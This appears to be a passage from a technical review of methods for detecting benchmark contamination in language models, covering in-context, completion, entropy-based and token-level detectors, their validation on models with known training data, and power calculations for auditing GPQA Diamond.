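*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which compares how well a model predicts a text from a dataset with and without similar texts before it. The similar texts usually improve the prediction because they reveal the format, vocabulary and style. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the extra text helps little and may even disrupt the recall of a memorised sequence.

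1. For each question x, the evaluator calculates the average log probability of its tokens when the model sees x alone.
2. The evaluator puts one or more other questions from the same benchmark in front of x and calculates the average for x again.
3. The difference, Δ(x), is the second average minus the first.
4. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which Δ(x) is negative:

CoDeC score = (number of questions with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of questions)

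Take five questions with invented values, each preceded by one other question in the second measurement.

| Question | Alone | After another question | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1.40 | −1.52 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −1.95 | −1.90 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −1.10 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −1.60 | −1.71 | −0.11 |

The added question lowered the model's confidence in three cases out of five, so the score is 60%. The score counts only the sign of each change, so question 4 adds as much as question 5, even though the model's confidence fell much further on question 4.

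Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets in their experiments scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the invented result would be inconclusive. A very varied dataset can score high even if the model has never seen it, because a random companion question helps the model little with the next one, leaving Δ as likely to fall as to rise. GPQA's mix of subjects may raise its score in this way. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend running several models on the same benchmark and looking for one whose score stands out.

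The method needs token probabilities and has no formal null hypothesis. An evaluator can still calculate the sampling error by treating each question as a separate trial. For 198 questions and a score of 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can't be used to tell whether contamination or something else produced the score.

When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions outside that part. CoDeC thus responds to familiarity with a type of question, whether or not the model has seen the benchmark's questions. That makes it one of the few detectors that might catch soft contamination, but it also means that a high score can't prove exposure to the benchmark. A model trained on a large set of generated graduate-level science questions, like the ones NVIDIA made for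 Nemotron 3 Nano, might get a high CoDeC score on GPQA without having seen any GPQA questions.

### Working from the output alone

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to services that return only text. They give the model the beginning of a document and check whether the next token it writes is the actual next token. Then they repeat this with other documents from the same dataset placed in front. For each position j they record

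δⱼ = (1 if correct with context, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct without context, otherwise 0)

A value of +1 means that the context helped, −1 that it hurt, and 0 that it made no difference. The contamination score is the share of changes that were for the worse:

score = hurt / (helped + hurt)

In one illustration, a small Pythia model continued two patent texts. For the patent in its training data, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, a score of 85%. For the other, from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, a score of 9%.

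Context changed the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the document and the added context. The context consists of 100-token extracts from the three most similar documents in the dataset. Testing 100 documents takes at most 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200 queries.

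The test doesn't need probabilities, but it does need a service that supports prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply so that the model continues a text instead of starting a conversation. Some providers have withdrawn prefill for newer models. The test has no formal null hypothesis. For commercial models, Lau and colleagues compare each score with the same model's score on texts from 2026, which assumes that these texts are new to the model and otherwise similar to the texts being tested.

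They also tried the test on two open-weight models from 2026, Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through commercial services. Neither model's scores on data it had very likely seen differed clearly from its scores on the 2026 texts. They think strong models are too good at prediction for the method. If a model already gets nearly every token right, context can change its predictions very little, and the score depends on a few positions. An evaluator with enough hardware to run these models could read the probabilities directly, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so large that many evaluators will have to rely on someone else's servers even though the weights are public.

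### Completing a question from its beginning

A completion probe is easier to explain to an outsider than any of the scores above. The evaluator shows the model the first part of a test question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. Qin and colleagues used a related method, in which they let models continue past an answer to see whether more test questions followed, without supplying any part of those questions.

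*Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues' study of the gains from random rewards, used a completion probe to test whether Qwen2.5 had been trained on the mathematics problems in question. In one example from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the benchmark, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question.

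The completion rate is the share of questions that the model completed exactly. Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the wording overlapped, and how often the model reached the correct answer from the incomplete question. The completion rates below are percentages, grouped by how much of the problem the model saw.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1-8B, 80% shown |
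|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC | 36.1 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| MinervaMath | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

When shown only the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500 and none in the two newest sets. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Mathematical skill is unlikely to supply the missing part of a question, so memorisation of MATH-500 is by far the best explanation.

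The informal null hypothesis is that the model completes test questions no more often than comparable new ones. This assumes that nobody could guess the ending from the beginning. That assumption fails in the 80% column, where Qwen completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 (five problems) and Llama 10% (three), probably because the last fifth of a competition problem is often a stock phrase. An evaluator should therefore hide more than the last fifth, and should always include questions that are newer than the model.

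MinervaMath dates from 2022, yet the Qwen model could complete almost none of its problems. Either the problems were missing from the training data or the model was trained on them too rarely to reproduce them. A completion probe can't distinguish these two cases because it detects only verbatim memorization.

Post-training can also hide memorization. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the next generation of the family, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown 60% of each, while its post-trained version completed 7.4% despite the same exposure in pretraining. The prompt format also affects results. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the truncated problems in the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of correct answers on them fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. A completion probe is therefore best run on the base model, if there is one, with plain text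 as input.

The probe needs only the model's output, but on a chat service the evaluator usually can't avoid the chat template. For a multiple-choice benchmark like GPQA, the wrong options make a good target because a capable model may work out the correct answer but can't derive the exact wording of three wrong ones.

### Problems used in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leaves a different trace because it reinforces the model's own successful attempts at a problem, without directly raising the probability of the question or of a published solution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, found that likelihood scores were little better than chance at identifying problems used only in this stage of training.

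They look instead for a narrowing of the model's reasoning. If a model earns rewards for the same approach to a problem again and again, it tends to settle on that approach. Their method, Self-Critique, measures this through entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v))

If two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, H is 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06.

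1. The model solves the problem, always choosing the most probable token. The evaluator records the entropy at every step, which gives a sequence E₁.
2. The evaluator shows the model its own solution and instructs it to solve the problem in a different way. This gives a second sequence, E₂.
3. The evaluator pads the shorter sequence with zeros and calculates

score = cosine similarity(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

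Cosine similarity is 1 for sequences with the same pattern and 0 for sequences with no overlap. If the solutions have 400 and 500 tokens, the length factor is 0.8, so the score cannot exceed 0.8 however similar the patterns are. A high score suggests that the model followed the same solution path despite the instruction to take a different one.

Entropy from a single answer would not be enough, because reinforcement learning also lowers entropy on problems the model has never seen. The second answer is meant to separate this general effect from a tendency to repeat one particular solution. That works only if the problem has more than one reasonable solution. If it has just one, an uncontaminated model might also give two similar answers. Tao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and logic problems, and it is unclear whether it works on multiple-choice science questions.

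Self-Critique ranks problems but has no null hypothesis. The evaluator needs only the few highest token probabilities at each step. Using the top 3 instead of the top 50 barely changed the results.

In one experiment, Tao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had probably been in its pretraining data. Self-Critique worked much better on the questions for which a likelihood score showed little sign of pretraining exposure. An evaluator testing a 2026 model on GPQA faces the same overlap between pretraining and reinforcement learning data, and could start with a likelihood score, then apply Self-Critique to the questions with the weakest sign of pretraining exposure.

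### Matching detectors to routes

No detector covers every route by which benchmark questions can enter training data, so an evaluator should begin with the routes that seem plausible for the model. The table lists the detectors that could in principle detect contamination by each route. This list is inferred from how the detectors work, and those in the middle column may be inaccurate in practice.

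| How the questions got in | Detectors that could register it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test file from the web | Order test, completion probe, likelihood scores, dataset inference, CoDeC, token test | Shuffling removes the order, and a single copy leaves a faint trace |
| Scattered questions from forums or papers | Completion probe, likelihood scores | A few seen questions get lost in an average over the whole benchmark |
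| Reworded copies | CoDeC, token test, and perhaps likelihood scores | The model has no exact wording to recite |
| Translated copies | Completion probe and likelihood scores, run on a translation | The evaluator's translation may differ from the one in the data |
| Fine-tuning examples | Likelihood scores on the answers, dataset inference, CoDeC | Training may leave the probability of the questions unchanged |
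| Reinforcement learning problems | Self-Critique | Earlier exposure in pretraining blurs the signal |
| Answers from a contaminated teacher | None reliably | The student's data may contain no benchmark text at all |
| Inherited from another company's base model | The detectors for the original route, run on the base model | Later training may hide the trace |

The reworded GPQA items in Soofi S would fall in the third and fourth rows. An evaluator who ran only the order test on that model would have been checking for the original benchmark file, which was not in the training data.

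Open weights make most of this work possible. An evaluator can read the probability of every token in any text, leave out the chat template, and write the start of the model's reply without a provider's permission. The weights also stay the same, so others can repeat the measurement. A commercial service may change the model, hide the probabilities or force random sampling. Lau and colleagues, for instance, could not switch off random sampling for Kimi-k2.6.

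An evaluator who has the model's parameters can also use signals that ordinary services don't expose. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes a detector based on gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the parameters in response to a text. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes CatShift, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model on part of a dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model was already trained on that dataset. Some commercial services also offer fine-tuning, so CatShift doesn't require open weights.

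Finally, an evaluator can deliberately contaminate a copy of the model and see how a detector responds. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, whose training data is undisclosed, and its CoDeC scores rose above 90% on the datasets they used. But fine-tuning concentrates training on those datasets, and a few copies among trillions of pretraining tokens could be much harder to detect in the same model.

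## Checking the detector on models with known training data

All of these detectors can be wrong, so researchers measure how often by running them on models whose training data is public. This check needs a seen (positive) control, which is material from the model's training data, and a clean (negative) control, which is comparable material that the model never trained on. A good detector flags only the seen control.

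### Three detectors on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues checked three methods on 25 models with known training data. Dataset inference compares a benchmark with unseen text. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is a variant that generates the unseen text itself. CoDeC measures whether other questions from a benchmark help the model predict the next one. The models had up to 27 billion parameters and included four versions of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones.

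Most of the datasets came in two parts, a training split that developers may use and a test or validation split that they should hold back. The task was to flag the splits that a model had trained on and clear the rest. For the two forms of dataset inference, a p-value below 0.1 counted as a flag. CoDeC flagged splits that scored above 80% and cleared those that scored below 60%. Any score in between counted as an error.

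The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Sorting the cases by the true answer shows where they went wrong.

| Method | Seen data flagged | Unseen data cleared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 23 of 48 | 82 of 96 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 1 of 19 | 24 of 28 | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 25 of 48 | 46 of 96 | 71 of 144 |
| All three | 49 of 115 | 152 of 220 | 201 of 335 |

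A program that always answered "not in the training data" would have been right 220 times, more often than the three methods together. It would also be useless, so the overall percentage says little about a detector. The first column matters more to someone hoping to clear a model, and there the methods missed more than half of the data that the models had trained on. (Zarzecki and colleagues ran every method with default settings, so tuning might improve these numbers.)

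### Where the errors came from

Dataset inference gave its clearest false positives on OLMo 2. OLMo 2 was trained on the training split of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, but not on the training splits of MMLU or DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The method flagged all three splits in all three sizes of the model, so six of its nine flags were wrong.

The likely reason is that Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test split as the unseen text, and the two splits of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction. If the training split is easier to predict, the method reports exposure whether or not there was any. The same difference could have produced the three correct flags on GSM8K, so they are weaker evidence for the method than they appear.

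All three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the GSM8K training split, but their CoDeC scores on it fell from 86% for the smallest model to 56% and then 17% for the largest. By the usual thresholds, the smallest model was contaminated and the other two were clean. On the Pile, CoDeC gave every split a score above 80%, including those Pythia hadn't trained on. CoDeC responds to a model's familiarity with a kind of text, and the parts of the Pile that Pythia trained on closely resemble the rest.

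All seven medical models had trained on the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but dataset inference didn't flag it in any of them, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.99. CoDeC didn't flag it either; its highest score was 71%. Dataset inference did better on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, where it flagged the training split in four of the seven models.

It's unclear why MedQA was so much harder. Zarzecki and colleagues found that detection generally got worse on small, specialised datasets. Fine-tuning may also have raised the probability of the answers alone, and a MedQA answer is a few words at the end of a long description of a patient. If so, the score from a detector that averages over the whole text would barely change.

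These misses also weaken Zarzecki and colleagues' conclusion that Google's Gemma 3, whose training data is undisclosed, probably did not train on GSM8K's training split. They based this on its low CoDeC scores and on dataset inference not flagging it. But dataset inference also failed to flag seven models that had trained on MedQA, and the largest OLMo 2 model had a low CoDeC score on a split it had certainly trained on.

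Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because it had too little text. Zarzecki and colleagues first gave it 2,000 documents, about the size of an ordinary benchmark, from each of four parts of the Pile. It was right in 12 of 32 cases. It missed the training data every time, and for all four Pythia models it wrongly identified unseen posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, as training data.

The generator had so few documents to learn from that it wrote poor endings for the real snippets. A classifier using only the text could tell real endings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. Adding Pythia's likelihood scores barely helped, raising the AUC from 0.880 to 0.899 for one Pythia model on web text. The difference between real and generated text was so large that it hid any trace of training.

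Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each part. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method was right in 23 of 32 cases. It no longer raised false alarms, and it now flagged 7 of the 16 seen datasets. It still missed the web text and the Stack Exchange posts in every model. GPQA Diamond has only about a tenth as many texts as the samples that were already too small.

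### Why other checks give better results

Lau and colleagues report much lower error rates. They tested eight detectors on 11 older base models, setting each detector's threshold so that it should wrongly flag about 5% of unseen datasets. The table shows results for their own token test, which needs only the model's output, and for four detectors that use probabilities.

| Detector | Seen datasets flagged | Unseen datasets flagged |
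|---|---|---|
| Token test | 116 of 129 (90%) | 9 of 179 |
| CoDeC | 110 of 129 (85%) | 9 of 179 |
| zlib ratio | 26 of 129 (20%) | 9 of 179 |
| Loss | 21 of 129 (16%) | 11 of 179 |
| Min-K% | 16 of 129 (12%) | 10 of 179 |

CoDeC detected 85% of the seen datasets here but only about half in the 25-model study, largely because the comparison here was easier. The seen datasets were large parts of the training data, such as Wikipedia and GitHub code. The unseen ones were mostly newer texts and benchmarks, which differ from the seen ones in subject and date. In the 25-model study, Zarzecki and colleagues mostly tested whether the methods could separate two splits of the same dataset.

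Differences between the seen and unseen texts can make a detector look better than it is. One check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without any output from the model under test. If the classifier can tell seen from unseen texts, a detector might also do so without detecting any effect of training. Lau and colleagues' text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.72 on their datasets. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran the same check on six comparisons of their own in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. The AUC was about 0.95, so they did not count those comparisons as evidence about memorisation. When they instead split a single collection at random and trained a model on one half, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

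Lau and colleagues also fine-tuned 14 older models on random selections from 16 newer datasets, which gave 56 contaminated models. CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% and 0.86 for the token test. The zlib ratio's AUC fell to 0.55, from 0.76 in the first comparison, so some of its earlier success probably came from differences between the texts. Loss and Min-K% did far better than before, as expected after such concentrated training.

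A smaller experiment with GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, shows most clearly that the token test responds to training. A text-only classifier can tell the two benchmarks apart perfectly. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small Pythia model on neither benchmark, one or both, and measured the contamination score for each.

| Model fine-tuned on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
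| Neither | 7% | 6% |
| Both | 63% | 60% |
| GSM8K only | 53% | 7% |
| MBPP only | 7% | 64% |

The texts were the same in all four rows, and only the training changed.

Even the better detectors are much weaker on single texts. At a 5% false alarm rate, CoDeC flagged 35% of the documents that the 11 base models were trained on, and the token test flagged 17%. An evaluator may therefore get a usable result for a whole benchmark, but not a reliable list of leaked questions.

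### Exact, reworded and translated copies

Most of these checks used the original text. Shihab and colleagues measured how much of the signal remains when the training data contains altered versions instead. They continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a very small model, with 200 added items from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They included four copies of each item and held back another 200 items for comparison. The copies came in four forms: exact text, paraphrases, shuffled words, and answers alone.

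For each form, they trained five models with different random seeds, plus a matching clean model for each seed on the same background text without the added items. The detector was the ordinary loss. They measured efficacy as the gap between the detector's mean scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on clean items. They subtracted the matching clean model's gap on the same items from each contaminated model's gap. The last column converts each signal to an approximate AUC, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

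| Form of the copies | Signal, average of five runs | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Answers alone | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Paraphrasing removed about a third of the signal, so a loss-based detector can register reworded copies, at least under these conditions. The detector found no measurable signal in models exposed only to the answers. Before the subtraction, those models had seemed to show a signal of 0.19, but so did the clean models. Without the clean models, Shihab and colleagues would have reported a difference between the two sets of items as a trace of contamination.

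The order of the four forms was the same in all five runs, but the experiment was small, and none of the differences between neighbouring forms was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The doses also differed, since only 138 of the 200 items had a paraphrase that passed the automatic checks. Pythia may have originally been trained on some SQuAD items, so the experiment measured only the effect of the additional copies. It's unclear whether the numbers would hold for a model thousands of times larger, for one or two copies instead of four, or for multiple-choice science questions.

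Translation can hide contamination even better. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. They varied the share of test questions they included, then tested the models on MMLU in English.

| Model | English MMLU score, no Arabic test items | English MMLU score, all Arabic test items |
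|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

All four scores rose, but Min-K%++, run on the English questions, never reached an AUC above 0.44. Another probe shuffled the options, hid a wrong one, and checked whether the model gave the hidden option's original position. After training on half of the translations, Llama did so in 64% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the other models, the probe showed at most a weak sign of contamination.

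Some of the gain may come from extra practice with exam questions, because the models trained on translations also trained on more text overall. Gemma's score rose only from slightly below the 25% expected from guessing to slightly above it. Abbas and colleagues also did not run Min-K%++ on the models trained without translations, so we don't know how it scores models that have not seen the test questions. Still, the results suggest that a detector run only in English could easily have missed the German GPQA items in Soofi S.

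Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer. Agreement rose sharply after exposure in some models, from 27% to 85% in Gemma. In Mistral, which gained the most on MMLU, it rose only from 24% to 31%. A capable model might also give consistent answers across languages because it has learned the subject, so Abbas and colleagues present agreement as a diagnostic and not as proof of exposure.

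Developers can also hide contamination deliberately, and the detector may make more errors on models where they have done so than it did on models with honestly documented training data.

### What post-training does to the evidence

Most people use models after post-training, and two sets of results seem to disagree about whether detectors still work at that stage. In one, Lau and colleagues ran the token test on fine-tuned versions of Pythia, RWKV-4 and OLMo, some of which had also been trained on human preferences. The signal from pretraining was mostly intact. In the smaller Pythia model, the AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 0.97 both before and after post-training. The largest drop was in OLMo 7B, from 0.91 to 0.86. Across eight post-trained models, the test flagged 81 of 90 seen datasets and 8 of 128 unseen ones.

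By contrast, Tao and colleagues found that likelihood scores did little better than chance at detecting problems used only in reinforcement learning. The table shows the average AUC over two sets of competition mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles.

| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
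| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique, the paper's own method, did better but would still make many mistakes. These averages are also imprecise because each competition has only 30 problems. The models trained on half of them, and an AUC from 15 seen and 15 unseen problems has a standard error of about 0.1.

Both findings can be true because they concern traces of different kinds of training. Lau and colleagues looked for text from pretraining, which directly raises the probability a model assigns to that text. Later training changed how the models respond to users but apparently left most of those probabilities in place. Tao and colleagues looked for problems used in reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the probability of the problem text. They therefore ran the older detectors on the model's own answers instead of the questions, but still found almost nothing.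 A detector could thus find an old copy of GPQA in a model's pretraining data and miss the same questions in that model's reinforcement learning data.

Results also depend on how a test elicits the text. Post-training sharply lowered Qwen3-14B's completion rate, but Lau and colleagues' test elicits only one token at a time and is less sensitive to such changes.

Their post-trained models were fairly old and had at most 14 billion parameters. Developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that traces of pretraining survive this heavier training equally well.

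### An audit of three current models

In November 2026, Lau and colleagues published results for three much stronger open-weight models: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developers have not published the training data, but each model has almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, which can serve as a seen control. Lau and colleagues used Reddit posts and AIME mathematics competition problems from 2026 as clean controls.

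The table gives the token test's scores in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets. A higher score suggests more familiarity.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 49 [42–57] | 42 [35–50] | 58 [52–64] |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 54 [46–61] | 44 [33–57] | 60 [53–67] |
| MMLU | 21 [16–28] | 25 [16–34] | 34 [27–42] |
| GPQA Diamond | 20 [15–25] | 39 [32–45] | 57 [51–63] |
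| Reddit, 2026 | 46 [39–53] | 48 [40–56] | 48 [39–58] |
| AIME 2026 | 30 [18–41] | 52 [36–67] | 50 [37–61] |

The seen control, Wikipedia, failed. It scored close to the 2026 Reddit posts in Kimi K2.6, below them in DeepSeek-V3, and only somewhat above them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with overlapping intervals. MMLU scored below both clean controls in all three models, although the gap to AIME in Kimi K2.6 is within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the MMLU scores would mean that a benchmark from 2020 is less familiar to the models than texts from 2026, which is hard to believe because copies of MMLU questions are common on the web.

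Lau and colleagues attribute the detector's poorer results on the newer models to these models' strength at prediction, which leaves few positions where context can change the prediction. The older models had enough such positions for the detector to distinguish seen from unseen text.

Other explanations are less convincing. The provider of Kimi K2.6 forced some randomness in the output, but when Lau and colleagues added even more randomness to older models, the AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have trained on some of the 2026 texts, which would raise the scores of the clean controls. But DeepSeek-V3 is too old to have trained on those texts, and its seen control also failed.

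The GPQA row alone does not show that Kimi K2.6 is clean or that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is contaminated. Kimi K2.6 scored about as low on MMLU as on GPQA, so it seems to score low on benchmark questions in general. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's GPQA score is almost the same as its Wikipedia score, but the interval for the GPQA score overlaps with those of both clean controls.

A negative result is informative only if the detector would probably have flagged a contaminated model. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model trained on a benchmark, and the error rates from the 11 older models apply. CoDeC gave negative results for 95% of the unseen datasets and 15% of the seen ones, so a negative result would lower the probability to about 13%. Min-K% gave negative results for 94% of the unseen datasets and 88% of the seen ones, so the probability would fall only to 48%. If a detector cannot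 tell Wikipedia from new text in the suspect model, there is no reason to think it would detect training on GPQA, and a negative result leaves the probability at 50%.

Passing this control would not be enough either, because Wikipedia appears in training data in many copies and versions, while a benchmark question may appear only once, reworded or in another language. The seen control should therefore resemble the suspected exposure. For GPQA, an evaluator could write new science questions, fine-tune a copy of the model on a few paraphrases of them, and test whether the detector detects the exposure. This is feasible for a model with a few billion parameters, but few evaluators could do it with one as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

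## Reading a negative result

If an evaluator runs a contamination test on the 2026 model with all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and the result is negative, the model may be clean, or it may have trained on some of the questions and the test missed it. To weigh these possibilities, the evaluator needs to know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a given amount of contamination when that amount is present.

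A test's power depends on how many of the benchmark's questions the model trained on. A test that would almost certainly flag a model trained on all 198 questions could be almost useless against one trained on 20. Shihab and colleagues derived a formula that calculates power from only the exposed fraction α, the number of questions and the detector's efficacy.

### A mixture of seen and unseen questions

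The detector gives every question a score. If the model never trained on a question, the score comes from a distribution P₀. If it did, the score comes from another distribution, P₁. When the model has trained on a fraction α of the benchmark, the score of a randomly chosen question follows the mixture

Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

With α = 0.1, nine scores in ten come from P₀ and one in ten from P₁. The evaluator gets the scores without labels and has to decide whether any of them came from P₁.

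If a detector's scores have the same distribution on questions a model has trained on (P₁) as on questions it hasn't (P₀), no test of those scores can detect contamination. The mixture (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁ then equals P₀ for every α, so even a fully contaminated model produces the same distribution of scores as a clean one. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will also flag 5% of contaminated models, and adding questions does not help. This happens when an order test is run on a file that someone reworded and shuffled. As far as Shihab and colleagues could measure, it also happened with ordinary loss on models that had trained on answers alone. A different detector might still pick up the same exposure.

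If the distributions differ, the efficacy, e, is the gap between their means in standard deviations of the clean scores. The simplest test compares the average score of all m questions with the average for clean questions. We can then derive the smallest fraction of contaminated questions that this test can reliably detect.

1. Exposure shifts the average by α times the gap, because only a fraction α of the scores come from P₁.
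2. The average of m independent clean scores has a standard error of the clean standard deviation divided by √m.
3. Measured in standard errors, the shift is therefore α × e × √m.
4. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate reports contamination when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the clean average.
5. For the average to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the shift has to exceed it by another 0.842 standard errors, which makes about 2.486 in total.

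Setting α × e × √m equal to 2.486 gives

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Doubling the efficacy halves the detectable fraction. Doing the same with more questions takes four times as many.

Here m is the number of questions, not the number of measurements. An evaluator might ask the model each Diamond question ten times, or score ten rewordings of it. This may make the score for each question steadier, but m is still 198. Using 1,980 would make the test look about three times as sensitive as it is.

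### The calculation for GPQA Diamond

The square root of 198 is about 14.07, so the smallest detectable fraction is about 0.177/e. This assumes the evaluator knows the clean average almost exactly from a very large set of comparable unseen questions.

Most papers report a detector's AUC instead of its efficacy. To convert one into the other, assume that seen and clean scores follow bell curves of equal width. In units of the clean standard deviation, the difference between a random seen score and a random clean score then has a mean of e and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(e/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for e gives

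e = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

| AUC | Efficacy | Smallest detectable fraction | Questions out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 99% | 197 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 49% | 98 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 24% | 47 |

The formula gives a fraction above 100% at an AUC of 0.53, the top of the range for Min-K% on web text. Even if a model had trained on every Diamond question, a test with that AUC would flag it only about 44% of the time.

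The same reasoning gives the power for any exposed fraction, which is Φ(α × e × √m − 1.645).

| Exposed questions | Power, AUC 0.55 | Power, AUC 0.60 | Power, AUC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 8% | 13% | 27% |
| 50 (25%) | 15% | 35% | 83% |
| 99 (50%) | 35% | 81% | over 99% |
| 198 (100%) | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty questions are worth up to ten points of the score, and none of these detectors would be likely to notice them.

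The evaluator can increase m by testing GPQA's whole main set of 448 questions, which lowers the detectable fractions to 66%, 33% and 16%. This is a good idea if the model is likely to have been trained on a copy of the main file. If it was trained on Diamond alone, the other 250 questions are clean, and including them reduces the test's power.

Clean questions are usually the scarcer resource. With n₀ of them, Shihab and colleagues replace m by

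m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With 198 clean questions to compare against, m_eff is 99, and the detectable fraction rises to 70% for an AUC of 0.60 and 34% for an AUC of 0.70. With 50 clean questions, the detectable fraction is 53% for an AUC of 0.70, but for an AUC of 0.60 the test would fall short of 80% power even if the whole benchmark had been exposed. Experts had to write GPQA's questions, so writing even 50 comparable new ones would take considerable effort.

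A better statistical analysis of the same scores can only help so much. Shihab and colleagues prove a ceiling for every possible test with false alarm rate τ:

power ≤ τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

The quantity ρ measures how much P₁ differs from P₀ in everything the audit records, and no score's efficacy can exceed it. For bell curves with an AUC of 0.70, ρ is about 0.86. If the model trained on ten Diamond questions, the simple average has 13% power, and no analysis of those scores could have more than 38%. To exceed 38%, the evaluator needs different measurements or more questions.

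### Why these figures are optimistic

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on small models they had trained on one half of a text collection. They used the formula to choose how many texts should give 80% power for an exposed fraction of 20%, then ran the test 200 times with that many. Nine combinations of model and collection passed the main check that seen and unseen texts were comparable. All nine fell short of 80% power, ranging from 1% to 74%.

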